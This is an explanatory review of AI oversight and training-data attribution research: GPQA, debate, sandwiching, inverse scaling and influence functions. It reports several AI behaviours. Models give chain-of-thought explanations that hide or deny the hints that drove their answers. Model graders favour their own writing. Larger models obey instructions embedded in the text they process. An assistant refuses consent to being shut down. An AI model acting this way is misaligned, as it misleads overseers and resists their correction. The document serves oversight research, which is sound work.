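### GPQA and questions that outsiders cannot answer

The judges in the debate study lacked only information, since anyone could have answered the questions after reading the story. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that debate might work differently when the expert has knowledge or skills that a judge cannot quickly acquire. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, the same month as the debate study, covers this case.

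Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-choice questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", or impossible for a clever outsider to answer by searching the web. Other specialists, who had doctorates in the field or were studying for them, then answered the questions independently, as did highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted access to the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that they recognised in retrospect. The non-experts spent over half an hour on each question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

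The gap between the non-experts' 34% and the specialists' 74% makes the test useful for oversight research, because researchers can give non-experts an adviser and measure how far their accuracy rises towards that of the specialists. This works only if the official answers are right, and the specialists' scores suggest that some may not be. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of the test, therefore keeps only 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This should make the answers more reliable, but it also guarantees low scores for those non-experts. Bowman had made a similar objection in 2021 to test sets that keep only the questions a chosen model fails.

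GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By late 2025, AI developers were reporting scores just above 90% on Diamond for their best models, or about 180 of the 198 questions. If those figures are roughly right, Diamond has little room left to measure progress among the strongest models, and some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the answer key. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described Diamond in May 2026 as a useful way to distinguish the best models.

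When a model answers about nine in ten GPQA questions correctly, the simplest oversight experiment no longer works well, because a non-expert could match that score by copying every answer. The experiment would then measure how much people trust the model and show very little about whether they can catch its mistakes. Researchers can still use the questions if they make the model unreliable on purpose, for example by telling it to defend a wrong answer, as in consultancy and debate. Non-expert judges would need as much help as they did in 2023. But GPQA cannot show how to supervise a model on questions that specialists cannot answer either, because researchers would have no trusted answers to compare with.

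### Explanations that leave out the reason

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it states what actually drove the answer. Supervisors could read a faithful chain of thought to spot bad motives. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful.

The researchers added features to their prompts that pushed the model towards a particular answer. In one version, the prompt began with several worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)", and in another, the user suggested an answer. They asked GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 to reason step by step through 13 kinds of difficult question. When the prompts favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models usually wrote a plausible argument for the wrong answer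 and systematically left out the feature that had influenced them. On questions about social groups, they also justified answers that matched stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype.

Because the researchers had added the influence themselves, they could compare answers with and without it and see that it made the difference. The study showed that a convincing explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody has such a comparison for every answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. One sign is a model that gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and finds a different argument each time. Newer reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were generally more faithful by these measures, but not entirely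 faithful.

Other recent results also suggest that reasoning models explain their answers more faithfully than other models, but not reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. That comparison used only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, on one multiple-choice test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers a gap between the reasoning that openly released models write before answering and the answer they show the user.

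Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an explanation can leave something out and still describe the steps that led to the answer. But the omission may be what matters to a supervisor, so some researchers measure "monitorability" separately. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors, which varies sharply between model families. On the evidence so far, a suspicious chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, but a hidden influence is possible even when the chain of thought looks clean.

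### Models that prefer their own writing

Developers increasingly use language models to grade models' answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. This form of oversight fails if graders favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own answers because they recognise them.

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, along with human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarize them too. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick either the better one or the one it had written. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because position strongly influenced the models' choices. On average, reversing the order changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in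 89%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models did better than chance. They also tended to prefer their own summaries. To test whether recognition caused this preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. Self-preference grew roughly in proportion to recognition accuracy.

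Panickssery and colleagues checked that the extra training had not simply improved the models' summaries, which could also explain why a model prefers its own. The original models slightly preferred their old summaries to the new ones. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

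Panickssery and colleagues said that these results support the causal claim without proving it. They had no independent human ratings of quality, so they could not measure directly how much of the preference was unfair. They tested only summaries, and other researchers had found different patterns elsewhere. In one earlier test with short fables, GPT-4 recognised its own work less than half the time. The results are still worrying for oversight, because a company that uses a model to check copies of itself may be getting a weaker check than it thinks if the model can recognise their text. Hiding who wrote a text might help, but models that recognise style could still identify the writer.

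### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The group also helped run a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) described the results. Developers first train models to predict text. Larger models do this better, which usually makes them better at other tasks too. The organisers suspected that better text prediction made models worse at some tasks, which would mean that the training objective was teaching something undesirable.

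The contest offered a $100,000 grand prize, five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then ran them on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one company's models. The contest drew 99 submissions in two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned. None won a larger prize, because no entry convincingly showed that the failure it demonstrated would matter in the real world.

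The winning tasks were mostly easy for people. One asked models to complete a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar ending, "fonder". Another put "not" into ordinary questions, and larger models were more likely to answer the original question. In a third, the examples in the prompt showed people making bets and winning whenever the odds were good. The final question described somebody who had made a bad bet and won anyway, and larger models were more likely to call the bet the right decision.

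Some of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was bigger than the contest's models, and found that performance on six of the eleven eventually recovered as the models grew. McKenzie and colleagues counted seven, but noted that on three of those the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 later did almost perfectly on some tasks but still failed the quotation task. Bowman had made much the same point in 2021, complaining that researchers judged language models by their predecessors' failures.

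A more troubling decline appeared on a task that required models to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved with size at first, because the smallest models could not do the task, then declined as larger models began to follow the embedded instructions. This weakness is a serious problem for any system that reads untrusted documents, and McKenzie and colleagues expected it to persist because models had no reliable way to distinguish a developer's instructions from the text they were processing.

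Larger language models usually do better, but researchers continue to find exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reported inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, among four families of openly released models. Part of this may be noise, because a larger model will do worse on some problems by chance when many are compared. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extended the idea to the computation models use while answering, with tasks on which they become less accurate as they use more.

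### Who did the work, and what companies supplied

Bowman is an author of all seven main studies but not the first author of any. The table lists who led each one, which authors were at NYU, and what companies contributed. MATS is a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with alignment mentors, and FAR AI is an AI safety research organisation.

| Study | Led by | Authors at NYU | Company models or money |
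|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one-turn debate | Alicia Parrish and Ethan Perez (NYU), Harsh Trivedi (Stony Brook University) | All but Trivedi | No models; some money from Apple and Samsung Research |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | Parrish and Trivedi | All but Trivedi | No models |
| Michael and colleagues, debate with a hidden story | Michael, Mahdi and Rein | All; Rein was also at Cohere and Bowman at Anthropic | GPT-4 access and credits from OpenAI |
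| Rein and colleagues, GPQA | Rein | Rein, Michael, Bowman and others | GPT-4, for comparison |
| Turpin and colleagues, chain of thought | Turpin | Michael, Bowman and others | GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 |
| Panickssery and colleagues, self-preference | Arjun Panickssery (MATS) | Shi Feng and Bowman, who was also at Anthropic | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2; computing from Google Cloud |
| McKenzie and colleagues, inverse scaling | Ian McKenzie (FAR AI and NYU) | Several, including Parrish, Perez and Bowman | Unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind; GPT-3 |

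Only the inverse scaling contest relied on models that outsiders could not get. For the other studies that used models, the researchers could rent access or, with Llama 2, run the model themselves. This let them show how models behave and train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, but they could not find out why GPT-4 behaved as it did because OpenAI did not release its internal workings.

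The debate experiments needed people's time more than computing power. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to the final results, because they had to build the software and hire and train debaters. According to their list of contributions, the work continued in Bowman's absence, with Michael leading the building of the platform, Rein leading the work on the AI debaters, and Mahdi working on the design and analysis. Bowman helped with direction, design and writing, and was the only person listed under funding. Money raised in his name was still paying for research at NYU while he worked at Anthropic. Both the debate study and the self-preference study acknowledge support to him personally from Eric and Wendy Schmidt and from Open Philanthropy, as well as grants from the US National Science Foundation.

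## Tracing model behaviour to training data: the Toronto work, 2022–2026

Grosse's group in Toronto worked on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples that caused a model to behave as it does. For example, if a chatbot asks its users not to switch it off, its developers may want to know whether it picked this up from science fiction or worked it out as a step in some plan. The direct test is to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. That is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers try to predict the result without retraining.

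Most of the Toronto work uses influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to check whether a few data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017.

### The formula, with three data points

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss, the sum of the model's errors on its training examples. Suppose somebody takes away one example, z. An influence function predicts that a measured output f, such as the probability of a particular answer, will change by

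Δf ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term is the gradient of the loss on z, the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the total loss. It is large in directions where a small change in the parameters makes the model much worse. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, therefore gives a small shift in those directions and a large one where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the output, ∇f(θ), converts the shift in parameters into a change in the output.

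The line y = θx, a model with one parameter, illustrates each step when fitted to the points (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2) with half the squared error as the loss. The best θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 7/6. The curvature is the sum of the squares, which is 6. At x = 1 the line gives 7/6, so it undershoots the point (1,2) by 5/6, and the gradient of that point's loss is −5/6. The formula predicts that removing this point will change θ by −5/6 ÷ 6, or about −0.139.

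Refitting the line to the other two points gives θ = 1, a change of −0.167. The prediction is too small because removing the point lowers the curvature from 6 to 5, but the formula still divides by 6. The same error carries over to any output. The line's value at x = 3 has a gradient of 3, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.417 when the real fall is 0.5.

| Point removed | Predicted change in θ | Change after refitting |
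|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.028 | +0.033 |
| (1,2) | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| (2,2) | +0.111 | +0.333 |

The formula is least accurate for (2,2), which supplies four of the six units of curvature. It wrongly ranks (1,2) as the most influential point instead of (2,2). In a data set of millions, a single example hardly changes the curvature, so this error mostly disappears. For simple models with one best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, influence functions agree closely with retraining. They go wrong on neural networks for other reasons.

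### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training has reached it. A large network has many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, to save money or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, and the inverse may not exist.

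Researchers usually get round this by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adding a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. The inverse of G + λI always exists. But in 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for neural networks with actual retraining, and concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous".

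Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to find where the mismatch came from. Juhan Bae was Grosse's doctoral student. They split it into five parts:

- A network that starts again from random parameters may settle on a different solution, but the formula describes a small move away from the present one.
- Damping holds the parameters near their present values, and retraining does not.
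- When training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula treats the model's response as a straight line.
- Software can only approximate the inverse.

They measured each part on tasks from medical classification to language modelling by deleting one random example at a time and retraining. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller.

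So the calculation was fairly accurate, but for a different quantity. Bae and colleagues called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, one starts from the finished model, with parameters θˢ, and looks for the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term pushes the model to do worse on example z, with strength ε. The first term, averaged over all N training examples, penalises changes to the model's other predictions, and the last penalises large changes to its parameters. With the usual loss functions, the first term has the same effect as further training on a data set in which the model's own predictions replace the correct answers. The PBRF therefore describes what the trained model would be like if it unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

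The difference was clear in a small network that Bae and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test error was −0.55 when they retrained from scratch, 0.22 when they continued from the finished network, and 0.98 when they used the PBRF. For four convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, the correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The order of the effects was harder to predict than their size. For one of these networks, LeNet, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, although the ordinary correlation was 0.93, so a few large effects probably account for much of the agreement.

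This rescues the calculation but changes what people can use it for. Bae and colleagues pointed out that finding mislabelled or unusually important examples does not require knowing exactly what retraining would do. But a writer who wants to know whether a chatbot would have been different without her book needs that information, which the PBRF does not provide.

Researchers have largely accepted the reinterpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the PBRF to choose training examples for controlling a model's behaviour, and notes that the damped formula gives the exact influence on it. Grosse's group also built on the PBRF in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*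 (2024).

### Making the inverse affordable

Researchers could also use the PBRF to check the faster approximations they badly needed. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The standard algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the answer in small steps without writing out the matrix. It may need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every output to be explained. Until 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

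Grosse already had a shortcut, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which he and James Martens had introduced in 2015 to make training faster. K-FAC treats each layer of a network separately and assumes that the signals entering a layer are independent of the error signals coming back from its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its share of the curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that share with two matrices of about a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, which a computer can invert easily.

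The independence assumption is only roughly true. In 2018 Thomas George and colleagues improved K-FAC with a method called eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. It keeps the directions that the two small matrices define but measures the actual curvature along each one, which adds another million numbers for the layer above. Fitting EK-FAC to a large model takes a lot of computation, but this only has to be done once per model. After that, each new question needs only some matrix multiplications.

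Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They tested it against the PBRF on small standard data sets and on a language model with 810 million parameters. It was about as accurate as LiSSA and, when there were several outputs to explain, orders of magnitude faster. Both did better than a method that ignores curvature. Grosse had not expected EK-FAC to do so well. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), he said the team had first thought of it as "a kind of naive baseline".

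### Searching the training data of Anthropic's models

Grosse did this work at Anthropic with Bae and another of his Toronto students, Cem Anil. The three are listed as equal core contributors, and nearly all the other authors, including Bowman, were at Anthropic. The team studied four Anthropic research models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

The researchers began each search with a prompt and a reply, often from a conversation with an early version of Anthropic's assistant. They then looked for the training sequences that most increased the probability of the reply. Each sequence was 512 tokens long, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

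EK-FAC had made the inverse practical to compute, but the formula also needs the gradient of every candidate sequence. Computing these for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model, and the researchers would have had to repeat this for every reply. They first tried to narrow the candidates with TF-IDF, an old search technique that scores documents by the distinctive words they share with a query, and kept the 10,000 best matches. This skewed the results, because it threw out any passage related to the reply in meaning but not in wording.

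They computed each training sequence's gradient once and used it for about 50 replies, since the gradient is the same whichever reply one is trying to explain. This required holding 50 sets of query gradients in memory, each normally the size of the model, but they found that they could compress these heavily with almost no loss of accuracy.

The researchers used the word-matching results to decide how many training sequences to search. For most replies, they estimated that about 5 million unfiltered sequences would include ten at least as influential as the top ten from word matching. They scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than any they found.

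#### Influence became more abstract in larger models

In one conversation, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared only short strings of words with this reply. One was about the Anglican churches in colonial America, which "had grown accustomed to existing" without bishops. For the largest model, the top sequence was a passage of science fiction in which a computer called Hal talks to the crew who are about to leave it behind. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and did not involve AI.

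The researchers found the same change with other kinds of reply. When the assistant worked out how many hair clips a girl had sold, the smallest model's top sequences included a legal document about the clips that secure a lift, while the largest model's included worked solutions to mathematical problems. The models differed less on simple facts, where even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

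Training text also influenced replies in other languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences that most influenced the shutdown reply and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. Their influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. In his talk, Grosse said that in the largest model English text influenced the translations as strongly as it influenced the original.

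These comparisons have weaknesses. Grosse and colleagues excluded sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens because most of them looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether these were errors or real effects. The examples they printed were also not always the top results. In a separate, more reassuring check, crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment read the top sequences for seven of the replies and found most of them relevant. But a reader may see a connection that played no part in training, so relevance does not prove influence.

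#### Many small influences

An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1, which would raise it by about 10%, were rare, and no sequence had an influence above 1 on any of the eight replies the researchers plotted. Even so, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the reply.

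Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant's typical replies drew on many documents rather than copying a few. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran it on six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. The top results always contained the passage itself.

This bears on whether the shutdown reply came from imitation or planning. Grosse and colleagues thought imitation was the simpler explanation, because the influential passages described machines or people that wanted to survive, and none was about complicated plans. They called this weak evidence. A model might have learned to plan from so many documents that none stood out. The assistant that wrote the reply was also larger than any of the four models, and had gone through further training that the calculation did not cover.

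#### Facts learned in one direction

The researchers noticed that, for the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages always mentioned the presidency before the name. That could have been a coincidence, if most documents happen to use that order.

They tested it with invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote different versions of this sentence and computed, without retraining, how much each would influence the model to produce the original if it were in the training data. Rewording the sentence hardly mattered as long as the name came last. With the name first, the influence was much lower, and it stayed the same when they deleted everything except the name. A document that put the name first would thus have taught the model to produce the words "Zorald Pfaff", but not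 the fact that he was the first president.

Translation worked in the same way. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on a reply that translated English into Mandarin. Reversing the order of each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggested that this happens because a network's lower layers represent the text it has already read, while its upper layers predict the next words, so what it learns about a name as input does not automatically help it to produce the name.

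Influence functions only describe small changes around the finished model, so real training might still have taught the fact in both directions. Owain Evans and colleagues soon checked this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and testing it in the other. The model did no better than chance, a failure they called the reversal curse. This result is the best evidence that influence functions can be useful on large models, because an independent retraining experiment confirmed a surprising prediction that researchers had made using them.

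### Following a model through its training

The 2023 study covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Grosse said in his talk that he ultimately wanted to understand fine-tuning, because if models ever began to scheme against people, the cause would probably be an unintended effect of that stage. Influence functions are poorly suited to studying fine-tuning because they use only the finished model and cannot account for when it saw an example.

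One alternative is to follow an example's effect through the whole training run, which researchers call unrolling. If an example shifts the parameters slightly at one step, every later step alters that shift. In a direction with curvature σ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the shift by 1 − ησ. Multiplying all these factors shows how much of the shift remains at the end, but it requires storing the model's parameters from every step. The largest model for which anyone had done this exactly had about 300,000 parameters.

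Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found a cheaper way, which they named SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and the average gradients as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, the formula's usual factor for a direction, 1/σ, becomes

F(σ) = (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps, the new factor in a steep direction (σ = 1) is almost exactly 1, the same as the old one. In a flat direction (σ = 0.01), the old factor is 100 but the new one is only 9.5, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move that far. Ordinary damping with λ = 1/(ηK), here 0.1, gives nearly the same result, 1/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9.1. This gives damping a justification it had lacked and provides a way to set λ, which researchers had been adjusting by hand.

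SOURCE also models how later training weakens the effects of earlier training. A following segment of the same length multiplies an earlier shift by e^(−ηKσ), which leaves about 90% of the shift in the flat direction and almost none in the steep one. In principle, the method can therefore identify which effects of a pretraining document remain after fine-tuning.

Bae and colleagues used six saved copies of each model, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions. They tested it by retraining models rather than using the PBRF. For each task, they chose 100 random subsets of the training data, trained a model on each subset between five and 100 times, and checked how well each method had predicted the ranking of the results. SOURCE beat the existing methods, most clearly on models that had not finished training or had trained in several stages. But the models had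 only 560,000 to 120 million parameters. The largest model in the Anthropic study had more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these, and repeating such a test at that size would take at least 500 training runs.

### Critics and replies

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. They blamed unavoidable errors in approximating the inverse Hessian for such large models, and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

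Grosse's group has worked on reducing errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC is fast, but its assumptions introduce an error that more computation can't remove. LiSSA can get arbitrarily close to the right answer but takes thousands of steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to choose better steps. With suitable settings, the first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer and later steps correct it. ASTRA needed only hundreds of steps in the paper's experiments.

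The correction made ASTRA's predictions more accurate. They had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged over several trained copies of the model. On a convolutional network, a type that EK-FAC handles badly, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues also found that the flat directions, which LiSSA neglects if stopped early, were essential to good estimates. Some of the failures critics had seen may therefore have come from poor approximations rather than from influence functions themselves.

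A rank correlation of 0.5 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. A correlation of that size is good enough to shortlist documents for a researcher to investigate, but much too weak to show that a particular document caused a particular reply, as someone might want to in a copyright dispute.

SOURCE deals with unfinished training, at least on small models. The objection about parameters and behaviour is harder to answer. The formula uses the output's gradient to convert parameter changes into changes in behaviour, but this is a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. Grosse and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that the method could not capture learning in which several parts of a network must change together, such as the formation of circuits that let language models copy earlier patterns in a text. ASTRA computes the same formula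 more accurately, so it has the same limit.

Checking the estimates still takes a lot of computing, even when the models are small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, and its retraining checks took about 5,700 GPU hours. Most users will not run such checks, and will have to trust the estimates or compare several methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) recommends comparing methods, because relying on one type can give an incomplete view. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

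Other groups are trying different approaches. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards a text it has written, and slightly away from it, and see which training examples it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods on models whose training data is known, but still call the general problem open. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses EK-FAC and the 2023 study to trace individual components inside a model to the data that formed them, then changes the data to check the effect. In his 2023 talk, Grosse named combining data attribution with interpretability as one of the directions that interested him most.

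### What Toronto built and what Anthropic supplied

The ideas behind the 2023 study were mostly in place before Anthropic became involved. K-FAC dates from 2015, before the company was founded. The PBRF paper came from researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who acknowledged resources from the Province of Ontario, the Canadian government and corporate sponsors. Their experiments were small enough for a university to run, and the only language model they used had two layers. Grosse said that the Anthropic study "relies heavily" on Bae's doctoral work.

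Anthropic supplied the models, their training text and enough computing power to scan 10 million sequences. Its employee Nelson Elhage built the core software. Most of the puzzling replies that the study tried to explain also came from Anthropic's own assistant. Without this support, Grosse's group could have shown that EK-FAC was accurate on small models, but would have missed most of the findings about larger ones. The most interesting patterns were absent in models with 810 million parameters, which were already several times larger than any in the SOURCE experiments.

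Sources describe Grosse as both a visitor and an employee at Anthropic during this work. His own page gives no starting date there, but the biography for his 2024 Stanford talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, lists him as a member of its technical staff since 2022. In December 2023 he called himself a visiting researcher there, so the biography may have applied his later title to the whole period. He said that Bae and Anil "were working at Anthropic" too, though the study lists all three men as affiliated with Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute that Grosse helped to found. It is not publicly known whether Grosse needed or sought the university's permission to involve his students in outside work.

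The later papers returned to small models and mostly Toronto authors. On SOURCE, Grosse listed Anthropic as an affiliation alongside the university and the Vector Institute. On ASTRA he listed only Toronto institutions, and only one of his five co-authors, Elisa Nguyen of the University of Tübingen, was based elsewhere. He and Bae also worked on *What is your data worth to GPT?*, a 13-author paper on applying influence functions to large language models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) cites that paper. ASTRA, from July 2025, appears to be the Toronto group's latest paper devoted to improving the method.

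CIFAR renewed Grosse's chair in 2023 and lists Anthropic among his institutions. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences awarded him a fellowship for a project to determine which properties of a model a stage of training has changed, the problem that SOURCE had begun to address. The project also aims to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malicious plan, or to put an upper bound on how likely they are.

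That project is close to Grosse's work at Anthropic. In August 2026, he wrote on his own page that his job there focused on training data attribution, which he also listed first among his research interests. The Vector Institute lists his university and Anthropic papers together. Outsiders can tell them apart only by the affiliations and the size of the models, which are weak evidence of where an idea came from. They can use the published methods on any model whose parameters and training data they have, but to repeat the 2023 search they would need Anthropic's models and training text.

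## Bowman and Duvenaud at Anthropic, and Duvenaud's return, 2022–2026

Bowman and Duvenaud overlapped at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. Duvenaud lists a paper from that time, co-written by Bowman, on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Duvenaud then returned to Toronto and took up a question he thought companies could not answer. Bowman, who had come for a year, stayed to run a research group.

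### Bowman's first experiment at Anthropic

At NYU, Bowman usually left it to others to lead the experiments, but at Anthropic he started by leading one himself. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get consistently sound medical advice from a language model trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with a great deal of outdated or false material. They can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors come in only at the end, to judge how well they did.

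In the full version, the non-experts may also retrain the model, and researchers repeat the exercise until they have a method that works on the first attempt. People would then have some reason to trust that method with a system whose answers no expert could judge. Bowman and colleagues used a simpler version in which participants could only chat with the model and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

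They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY is the set of questions about long stories that the NYU group used in its debate experiments. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes, and reading one properly takes 15 to 30. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic assistant model with 52 billion parameters, and then another 100 without it.

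| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and 18 and 28 points higher than they had unaided. With a sample of 100 questions, chance could explain some of these differences, especially the smaller lead over the model. The estimates for experts are rougher, because the 90% is a guess by MMLU's creators and the 93.5% comes from readers who had no time limit.

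The participants worked out for themselves how to question the model. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked a separate true-or-false question about each possible answer and reset the conversation between questions so that the model could not build on its earlier answers. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. The model sometimes agreed too readily with a participant's misunderstanding.

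The participants still became too confident. The four participants' combined vote gave 99% confidence to its answers on 84 of the exam questions and 89 of the reading questions, but only 81% and 88% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues concluded that plain conversation was not reliable enough for high-stakes use, and that their results did not justify relying on it to supervise more capable systems.

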